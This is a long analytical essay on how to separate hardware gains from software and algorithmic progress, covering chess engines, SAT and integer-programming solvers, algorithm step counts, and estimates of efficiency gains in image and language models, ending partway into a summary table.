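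An analyst who can still run an old program can compare it directly with newer ones, without estimating how many rating points faster hardware adds. In 2013, the Computer Chess Ratings List rated Rybka 1.1, the leading program in 2006, at 2,892 and Rybka 4.1 at 3,102 on equivalent hardware. Grace reports the gap as 204 points, although the ratings differ by 210. Komodo, the highest-rated program using the same number of processors, was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1, so software alone added about 37 points a year over seven years.

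This is well above anything in the table, so the higher exchange rates look wrong, at least for recent years. The same conclusion may not hold for earlier decades, because almost all of the gain since 2006 came in one jump, and Grace warned against extrapolating from it to earlier years. She still thought it would be surprising if software had contributed almost nothing before 2006, given how much it contributed afterwards.

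The record for mixed integer programming is longer. From Bixby's test of CPLEX on 1,852 problems, Grace concluded that the software had roughly doubled in speed every year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combines results for CPLEX and Gurobi, a later commercial solver, and finds that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years. The gains varied widely between releases. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a chart by Bixby in which one release was almost ten times as fast as the one before. That release added cutting planes, which are extra conditions that rule out fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones.

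Time limits can hide much of the progress even when solvers run on the same machine. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly. The geometric mean speedup on 1,734 problems was 67.9. Doubling every year over those sixteen years would give a speedup of about 65,000, almost a thousand times as much.

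The time limit probably explains most of this gap. The 1991 version solved 15.0% of the 1,852 problems within 30,000 seconds, while the 2007 version solved 67.1% on the same hardware, so most of the older version's times are lower bounds. Bixby's chart compares each version with the next, so the limit reduces each measured speedup by less, and multiplying these speedups gives a much larger total.

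A test on one machine also measures the software's value only on that machine. A solver from 2007 might outperform older solvers because it uses methods that need a lot of memory, and its advantage might be much smaller on a computer from 1991.

### Crossed experiments

A crossed experiment tests whether the contribution of hardware can be subtracted from total progress. The analyst runs old and new software on both old and new machines, then calculates the gain from new hardware twice, once with the old software and once with the new. If the two gains are equal, the contributions of hardware and software add up to the total and the subtraction works. If they differ, part of the progress comes from combining new hardware with new software, and subtraction can't assign that part to either one.

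Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, carried out such an experiment with a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon machine from 2019. The three old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the three new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCal (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems solved.

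| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine | Gain from the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| Three new solvers | 94 | 191 | 97 |
| Gain from the new solvers | 41 | 111 | |

Fichte and his co-authors compared new solvers on the old machine with old solvers on the new machine. The new solvers came out narrowly ahead, by 94 problems to 80. The two groups tied at 124 when each was credited with every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and his co-authors concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the experiment as a sign that the two had mattered equally.

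The average rises by 138 problems from old solvers on the old machine to new solvers on the new one. The new machine alone adds 27 and the new solvers alone add 41. The remaining 70, about half of the total, appear only when the new solvers run on the new machine. An analyst would therefore subtract 27 problems for hardware and credit software with 80% of the progress if they measured the effect of hardware with old solvers, but subtract 97 and credit software with 30% if they used new ones. On a logarithmic scale the range is narrower but still runs from 45% to 68%.

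Individual solvers differ even more. Twenty years of hardware progress hardly helped Grasp, which solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 SAT Race, solved more problems than any other solver on the new machine (195) but fewer than any other new solver on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern processors.

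They also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. One tries values for the variables and backtracks at every dead end. It solved six problems on the old machine and four on the new one. Another also records the combination of values that caused each dead end, so that it doesn't try that combination again. It solved 31 problems on the old machine and 98 on the new one. The number of additional problems solved with better hardware therefore depends on the algorithm, and it can be close to zero.

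Fichte and colleagues limited every solver to 512 MB of memory and one processor core, even on the 2019 machine, so the results leave out two of the main ways hardware improved. They also excluded three other old solvers that each solved fewer than 20 problems on the new machine, which made the software gain look smaller. They warned that the results might not hold for other problem sets.

Koch and colleagues studied the same two decades of mathematical programming, but could test only three of the four combinations of old and new solvers and computers. They ran solvers from around 2001 on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern Intel i7, but ran current solvers only on the i7, because these 64-bit programs do not run on the old computer. They covered mixed integer programming and linear programming, the simpler problem in which no quantity has to be a whole number. For each problem they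 used the fastest solver of each period.

To measure the hardware speedup, they ran one old program, CPLEX 7, on 33 linear programs on both machines. The i7 was 21 times as fast on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. A second test with a different method gave a factor of about 20, or half that when other programs kept the rest of the processor busy.

A 20-fold hardware speedup over two decades is far below the usual trend. Doubling every 18 months for twenty years gives a factor of about 10,000, and doubling every two years gives about 1,000. Old code gains little from extra cores, new processor instructions or 64-bit addressing, which account for much of the improvement in modern chips. Koch and colleagues put the total speedup for mixed integer programming at about 1,000. Dividing this by the 18-month trend would wrongly imply that twenty years of software development had made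 the solvers ten times slower.

The opposite mistake is to multiply a software gain by a hardware gain that the programs did not benefit from. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a software speedup of 780,000 for integer programming between 1991 and 2015 and a hardware speedup of about 570,000 between 1993 and 2015, and multiplies them to get about 450 billion. Doubling every 18 months over those 22 years would give a hardware speedup of only about 26,000, so the quoted figure can hardly describe an ordinary processor, let alone one core running older code.

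Koch and colleagues then compared old and new solvers on the i7. The new solvers were about nine times as fast at linear programming and about 50 times as fast at mixed integer programming, or 22% faster a year. These averages cover only problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, which were 56 of 60 linear programs but only 105 of 339 mixed integer programs. In the most recent collection of 240 mixed integer problems, the new solvers solved 149 that none of the old ones could finish in a day, with a geometric mean time of 104 seconds.

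Koch and colleagues refused to combine the two groups into one number, because an analyst could then obtain almost any software contribution by changing the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. Counting each unsolved problem as taking the full time limit gives a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting it as taking a hundred times the limit, as some scoring rules do, raises the 24-hour figure to 8,125.

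Faster hardware would have done little for the unsolved problems. Giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of two, or twelve times as much computing, let them solve only 14 more problems. Software and hardware both did much to shorten solving times, but almost all of the increase in the number of solvable problems came from software.

The factor of 50 also includes some hardware progress. The new solvers could use up to eight processor threads, while most of the old ones used one, and a typical computer in 2001 had only one core. Developers had to redesign their algorithms to benefit from several cores, so the speedup from multithreading required both new chips and new code. Koch and colleagues count it as algorithmic, but one could equally attribute it to hardware.

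Graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel, have made it even harder to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used GPUs in 2020. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) presented a linear programming solver for GPUs and tested it on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, while the conventional solvers ran on a desktop processor. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a further improved GPU solver. A crossed experiment would have two empty cells here, because the conventional solvers cannot use the GPU and the new program is written for it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that mixed integer solvers have sped up by three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, and credits both algorithms and hardware without dividing the speedup between them.

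### Counting steps instead of seconds

Another way to separate software from hardware is to ignore the machine and count the steps an algorithm needs. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, did this for 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers.

They wanted to test a broad claim that was based on a single problem. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had in many areas "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, traces the claim to Grötschel's production-planning problem, which would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speedup,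 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

Sherry and Thompson measured how the number of steps an algorithm takes in the worst case grows with the size of its input, n. A simple sorting method compares every item with every other and needs roughly n² steps, while a better one needs roughly n · log₂ n. The simple method takes about 100 times as many steps for a thousand items, about 50,000 times as many for a million, and over 30 million times as many for a billion, so discovering the better method helps people with large data sets far more.

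| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced an exponential-time method with one whose number of steps grew much more slowly with input size. The median family improved faster than hardware only at an input size of about a trillion.

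Step counts usually drop constant factors, so an algorithm with 4n steps counts the same as one with n. This could exaggerate progress if newer algorithms had larger constants. One method for multiplying matrices, published in 1990, has such large constants that Sherry and Thompson knew of no program that uses it. They reconstructed the constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the algorithm families and found that including them made almost no difference to the measured improvement. The families whose constants they could not reconstruct may include the most complicated algorithms, where large constants are more likely.

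A larger limitation is that Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it was exact and reduced the number of steps in the worst case. Many advances in practical solvers meet neither condition for the problem as a whole. Koch and colleagues observed little theoretical progress in linear programming over the twenty years they studied, yet the solvers became nine times as fast through better handling of sparse data, better preprocessing and parallel computing. Sherry and Thompson's figures describe progress in published theory, so they can differ widely from the speedup a user sees.

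### Where the inputs are missing

For Go programs in 2013, none of the requirements was easy to meet. Programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is a free extra move given to a weaker player as a handicap. Estimates of how much extra computation improves play came from experiments with programs that choose moves by playing out many simulated games. Doubling the number of simulated games added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and further doublings added less and less.

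A single exchange rate is therefore wrong for a program that improves over many years. Suppose hardware doubles every 18 months and a program gains one stone a year, which we assume for illustration is worth 100 Elo points. If each doubling adds 100 points, hardware accounts for two thirds of the yearly gain. At a higher level of play, where a doubling might add only 50, it accounts for one third. Grace concluded that hardware accounted for around half, which is a reasonable rough middle value but does not apply to any particular year.

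The hardware was often unknown. Much of the data came from the KGS Go Server, where authors could run their programs on any computer and tended to use more powerful ones for important tournaments. At 100 points per doubling of computing power, a machine eight times as powerful would add 300 points without any change to the code, and an analyst who assumed ordinary hardware would count all of it as software progress. The type of machine also mattered, because the program Pachi gained less from extra computing on a cluster without fast shared memory than on a single machine.

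Factoring large numbers raises a different problem, because record attempts could use any amount of computing. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year, but the processor time behind the records rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990. Processor time here is measured in units of roughly constant computing power, such as a year on a 1 GHz processor, so the rise reflects the number of machines and the length of the runs as well as the speed of the chips.

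To subtract this contribution, an analyst would need to know how many digits a ten-thousand-fold increase in computing would add if methods stayed the same. Grace found it difficult to choose a reasonable expectation. She also had to join two incompatible data series, because records before 2000 measured processor time in a different unit. She left open how much of the extra computing came from hardware progress. A hardware trend alone would not show this, because people can also get ten times the computing for a record by spending ten times as much on the same kind of chips.

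### The size of software's share

Grace found that, overall, algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. This means algorithms were responsible for between a third and a half of the total progress, not half to all of it. If hardware contributes 1 and algorithms contribute between 0.5 and 1, the total is between 1.5 and 2. If hardware doubles every 18 months, algorithmic efficiency would double every 18 to 36 months, and the two together would double performance every 9 to 12 months.

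The range roughly summarizes Grace's cases, and some fall outside it. Her summary figure for SAT solvers, 5–15% less time per year, is about 11–35% of the contribution of hardware with an 18-month doubling time. CPLEX improved by one doubling a year, which is 150% of that contribution. The table compares other published estimates in log points, the scale on which the shares add up to 100%. The percentages are calculated from the factors in each source.

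| Task | Source | Software factor | Hardware factor | Software relative to hardware | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, about 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 9 | 20 | 73% | 42% |
| Mixed integer programming, about 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 50 | 20 | 131% | 57% |
| Integer programming, 1990s–2015 | *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* | 780,000 | 570,000 | 102% | 51% |
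| One production-planning problem, 1988–2003 | Sherry and Thompson | 43,000 | 1,000 | 154% | 61% |
| Magnetic spin simulations, 1970–1995 | Grace | 10 million | 1,000 | 233% | 70% |

The factors differ enormously, but software's shares lie between 42% and 70%. The two highest shares come from examples chosen to illustrate progress, the bias Grace warned about. In the spin simulations, hardware supplied three of the ten orders of magnitude, although the software factor was ten thousand times the hardware factor. Hardware's contribution therefore looks much smaller when the raw factors are compared than it does on a logarithmic scale. For physics simulations as a whole, Grace put hardware's share at roughly half.

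The economist Robin Hanson found this similarity puzzling. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a comment on a draft of Grace's report, he noted that a few large companies develop hardware while many small groups develop algorithms, so there is no obvious reason for the two to improve at similar rates. He thought the most plausible explanation was that faster hardware drives algorithmic progress. Researchers may have many decent ideas that they can test only once computers are fast enough. They may also know of better algorithms that have too much overhead to be useful on small machines.

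If Hanson is right, the subtraction removes only the direct effect of hardware. The indirect effect of hardware, through the algorithms it made possible, stays in the residual and looks like independent software progress. The results of Fichte and colleagues are consistent with this, since half the improvement in their experiment required new solvers and new machines together.

Hanson also predicted that serial algorithms, which run one step at a time, would improve more slowly once progress in the hardware for them slowed. The evidence since then is mixed. Koch and colleagues reported in 2022 that further speedups from hardware had mostly ended, while solvers were still improving significantly with every release. But part of that improvement came from running in parallel, and Hanson expected parallel algorithms to keep improving at the same pace.

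## Subtracting training compute in machine learning

For chess, Grace could use the speed of an ordinary computer as a rough proxy for the hardware behind a program. This does not work for modern AI, because developers buy more chips every year as well as better ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts annual growth at about 1.5 times for computing per dollar and about 2.5 times for spending on hardware. Multiplied together, these give about 3.75 times, close to the growth of about 4 times a year in training compute for the largest models over the last decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at 5 times a year.

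Over ten years, chip improvement of 1.5 times a year multiplies computing by 58, while growth in training compute of 4 times a year multiplies it by about a million. An analyst who subtracted only the chip trend would credit software with the remaining factor of 18,000, all of which came from larger budgets. Grace's factoring records had the same problem. Studies of AI therefore subtract the compute used to train each model. Developers often don't disclose this number, so analysts estimate it from the model's design, the amount of training data and the number of passes over the data.

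### Effective compute

Effective compute expresses better software as if it were a larger computing budget:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and another with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. If 2024 software needs a ninth as much compute as 2022 software to reach a given capability, the second model should be as capable as one trained with 2022 software and 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has risen by a factor of 144, which is 16 from training compute multiplied by 9 from software. In natural logs, 4.97 = 2.77 + 2.20, so software supplied 44% of the growth.

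Better training data also reduces the compute a model needs. These studies therefore measure software progress, although most call it algorithmic progress.

Nobody trained the imaginary model with 2022 software and 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gain has to be estimated by indirect comparison. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Training compute grew 300,000-fold over the same period, leaving a factor of 25 for software. That factor matches a measurement on image classifiers, and Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, acknowledged that it was unclear how well such measurements generalize to other tasks.

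The idea also fails for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that distillation lets a developer match the larger model with much less compute but, unlike a real increase in compute, does not help the developer surpass that model on the same budget.

### Matching an old result with less compute

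The most direct way to measure the efficiency gain is to see how little compute is now needed to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later classifiers from open-source code and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to match that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same years.

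The compute for a training run is the number of passes through the data multiplied by the number of operations per pass, and developers reduced both. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations, so total compute fell by a factor of a little over four. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each took half as many operations.

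Small decisions affect the measured gain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would be 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the training steps. This often made the newer classifiers look two to four times as efficient but hardly changed their final accuracy.

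A more serious objection concerns the choice of AlexNet's score as the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the pace found by Hernandez and Brown could vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a difficult one. To see why, suppose an old method has an error rate of 10% + 40%/√C, where C is compute in some convenient unit, and a new method has one of 5% + 40%/√C.

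| Target error rate | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 64 | 16 | 4 times |
| 12% | 400 | 33 | 12 times |
| 9% | Impossible | 100 | Infinite |

Every row compares the same two methods. At an easy target, a little extra compute makes up for the old method's weakness, but at a hard one no amount is enough. A yearly rate measured this way is therefore meaningful only if the target is stated with it.

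People still keep records of this kind because they are easy to understand. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at two series of training records, one for the small language model nanoGPT and one for the image collection CIFAR-10. AI systems contributed to some recent records in both series, but METR found no clear change in the slope of either. It called this somewhat puzzling, given how well AI systems had done on individual optimisation problems.

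### Fitting performance to compute and time

A regression uses all the models in a data set and does not depend on a single threshold. In its simplest form, the equation is

performance = a + k · ln(training compute) + c · year

The coefficient k is the gain in performance from a one-unit increase in the logarithm of compute, and c is the yearly improvement at constant compute. The rate of software progress is how fast the compute required for a fixed level of performance falls. When performance is the same after a year, k · Δln(compute) + c = 0, so the logarithm of the compute required falls by c/k. If k is 0.2 and c is 0.22, software progress is 1.1 log points a year, and each year the same performance takes a third as much compute as the year before.

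Compute has grown steadily, so a later model is usually also a larger one. If compute grows by exactly g log points a year, performance rises by k · g + c a year, and the data determine only this sum. Suppose performance rises by 0.55 a year while compute grows fourfold, or 1.39 log points. Each row in the following table fits these figures perfectly.

| Assumed k | c that fits the data | Software progress, c/k | Fall in compute needed per year |
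|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 4.1 log points | 61 times |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 1.4 log points | 3.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.4 log points | 1.6 times |

Training compute is easier to subtract in real data because developers release small and large models at the same time. But comparing those models works only if their software is equally good. An equation with one time trend assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, whereas *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found up to 61-fold differences between developers in the compute needed for the same capability.

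Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a more elaborate regression to more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers. They modelled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for the number of training images, and let each curve improve with time. In the compute curve, the coefficients were 0.159 per year and 0.154 per log point of compute. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.03 log points a year. At that rate, the compute required would halve about every eight months. The published central estimate is nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to the compute required falling by a factor of 2.5 each year, with an interval from 1.4 to 8.

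They found hardly any improvement over time on the data side (0.019 a year, not statistically significant). They also had to assume that most coefficients are probably close to zero, because their data set was too small to estimate so many unknowns otherwise. When they left this assumption out and refitted the model to resampled versions of their data, the coefficients for data took unrealistic values about 5% of the time.

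Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the gains in accuracy among their causes. As in the crossed experiment with SAT solvers, each cause's share depends on the order in which the causes are changed, so they averaged over all possible orders, a method called Shapley values. In the SAT experiment, this would credit hardware with 62 problems (the average of 27 and 97) and software with 76. For the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a later classifier, they credited algorithms with 65% of the gain and compute with 35%. For the step from AlexNet to the much larger ViT-H/14, they credited algorithms and compute with about 44% each and data with the rest.

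The best-known regression for language models is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.4), usually rounded to 3. Growth in compute contributed more to the improvement of language models over that period than better algorithms did.

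When Epoch AI repeated the calculation with updated data, the central estimate remained at 3, but the narrow interval widened to between 1.5 and 64. Anson Ho, a lead author, also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that assuming equal software across laboratories could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

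### A common scale for many benchmarks

Regressions over a decade need a measure of performance that lasts that long, and most benchmarks don't. Within a year or two, leading models score close to 100% and the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

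C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an s of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 would score 79%.

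Ho and his co-authors had 1,324 scores for 179 models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Shifting or stretching the scale would leave every predicted score unchanged, so they fixed it by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the scale can serve as the performance measure in a regression without assuming the answer.

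The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The trend hardly depended on the choice of benchmarks, since random subsets gave a median of 0.54. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on those they don't, but this difference is not statistically significant and equals about two and a half months of progress.

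Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. A single number can't show differences between domains, such as software engineering, where Fable scored 167 and Astra 164.

To turn capability into a rate of software progress, Ho and colleagues gave each model its own software term:

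C = k · ln(training compute) + q

The exchange rate k is again the difficult part. For their main estimate, they used families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Software is then constant within a family, so the differences in capability come from compute alone and the identification problem disappears. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated q for every model that had set a new record for capability, leaving out distilled models, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year:

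e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. The three families disagree, however, as the next table shows.

| Family used for k | k | Fall in compute needed per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

A low k means that extra compute improved performance only slightly, so more of the historical improvement is attributed to software. Ho and colleagues did not know why LLaMA 3.1 was different and were suspicious of its estimate, but they saw no strong reason to exclude it.

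The higher estimate of 20 times a year comes from an ordinary regression, which estimates k and a common time trend together from all the models. Its 95% interval runs from 7 to 40, narrower than the range for the families, but compute and time are hard to separate here for the reason given above. Ho and colleagues also estimated k from all the models while ignoring their dates. This gave a k of 0.22 and lowered the estimate of software progress to 2.7 times a year (1.1 to 6.5). That k is probably too high, because later models have both more compute and better software, and a fit that ignores dates attributes the gains from both to compute. The two estimates of software progress differ sevenfold, although both methods are defensible and use much the same data.

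Ho and colleagues' third estimate does not use k. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability and looked within each band for models that had used less compute than any before them. The median fall in compute was tenfold a year, with a range across the ten bands from twofold to 400-fold. They considered this method less reliable than their main one.

All three approaches express software progress as one yearly rate for both small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that one rate fits both. There is also some evidence that one rate doesn't fit every task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining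 compute. On four of six tasks, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising. If software made compute several times as effective every year on all tasks, most of these limits would probably have risen, unless scores were already near their ceiling.

### Catching up with earlier models

Once one developer reaches a level of capability, others can usually reach it with less compute, because they know it is attainable and may be able to train on the leading model's outputs. The rate at which they catch up is a separate quantity from the rate at which better software improves the best models, and it can be faster.

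Catch-up matters especially to governments that want to regulate AI by training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that the regulatory threshold would have to fall as dangerous capabilities required less compute, and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to develop them. It cites estimates of software progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year.

The upper end of that range comes from Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher measured the capability of models from 2023 to 2025 with an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold, which he rounded to 60, on an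 average weighted toward the lines he trusted most. These rates correspond to halving times of 2.9 and 2 months.

These lines often rest on a handful of models, so a single model can have a large effect. In an extreme case from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. That is an implausible rate of software improvement, and it arises because xAI, which made Grok 4, had used a lot of compute for the capability it got. One of Scher's lines, for a score of 45, fell 30,000-fold a year.

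A reader of Scher's analysis objected that the results depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believed their makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software, so any later model would look like a breakthrough in comparison. The reader suggested reporting one rate for catching up with such models and another for catching up with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

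Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer number to quote. He also pointed to three scores whose lines included neither model and still fell 16- to 26-fold a year. The reader withdrew the claim that the two models drove the results, though a drop from 57 to 44 after removing two data points still seemed large.

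Scher's estimate could also be too high because newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, or may have seen the questions. Many of them also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use, where his method does not count it. The estimate could be too low because he had to leave out many leading commercial models for which nobody had a good estimate of compute. His overall judgment, after considering other studies, was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

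When both sides made forecasts, their dispute turned out to be narrower than it had seemed. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of about 66 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, a model could reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicted about a thirteenth. He expected this measure to exaggerate catch-up progress, so he thought the underlying rate was lower than his forecast implied.

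Comparing models at the same compute gives a more modest result. Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, did much better than GPT-3 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU with the same amount of training compute. Using the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

### Removing hardware from prices

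Researchers can use prices to measure software progress without knowing any model's training compute, but the result describes the cost of running a model (inference), not the cost of training it. Gundlach and colleagues used a regression much like Zhu's to estimate how fast the price of running a whole benchmark fell at a constant score.

They ran the regression separately for open-weight models to keep changes in profit margins out of the estimate. Anyone can download and host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. They also kept only models that improved on earlier ones in either score or price. The price fell 4.60-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 4.68-fold a year on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

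The remaining step is to remove the contribution of cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues took the price of a fixed amount of computing to fall by 30% a year, leaving 70%:

- **GPQA-Diamond:** 4.60 × 0.70 = 3.22
- **OTIS Mock AIME:** 4.68 × 0.70 = 3.28

Multiplying by 0.70 is the same as dividing by the hardware gain of 1.43. In log points, the first result is 1.53 − 0.36 = 1.17. But the title of the cited hardware study refers to performance per dollar, and a 30% rise in performance per dollar cuts the price of computing by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give 3.5 and 3.6, a small difference compared with the 90% interval for GPQA-Diamond of 1.5 to 6.8.

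The choice of models makes a much larger difference. Across all open-weight models, the GPQA-Diamond price fell by a factor of only 1.21 a year. Adjusting for hardware lowers the factor to 0.85, which means that software became slightly less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed, which the benchmark does not measure. Restricting the analysis to frontier models is reasonable because buyers who want the cheapest adequate model will care about those, but the resulting figure of 3 describes the best models for the price, not the whole field.

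Even open-weight prices can fall for reasons other than hardware and software. In an older example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the compute needed to match the classifier ResNet-50 had fallen tenfold. In a public competition that began in 2017, the dollar cost of matching it fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, partly because of cheaper cloud services and better use of the chips. Developers can also train a small model for longer than usual, which raises the one-time cost of training but makes every later answer cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues do not subtract that extra training compute, so they count its benefits as software progress.

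*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) treats the price estimate as agreeing with the earlier regressions. The rates, in log points a year, are 0.92 for image classification, 0.99 for language-model pretraining and 1.17 for inference. The agreement is encouraging, but the studies cover different years and different kinds of cost, and each study's interval is wide enough to include much faster or slower progress.

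### The estimates side by side

None of the estimates fully covers post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and reason step by step, because there are too few public figures on the compute it uses. Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks, so leaving out post-training could change the estimates a good deal. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that software progress, counting all training compute, was around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He added that these numbers could easily change.

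The table gives the yearly fall in compute, or in hardware-adjusted price, at constant performance. Halving times from the original studies have been converted to yearly factors.

| Source | Held fixed | Data | Times less per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
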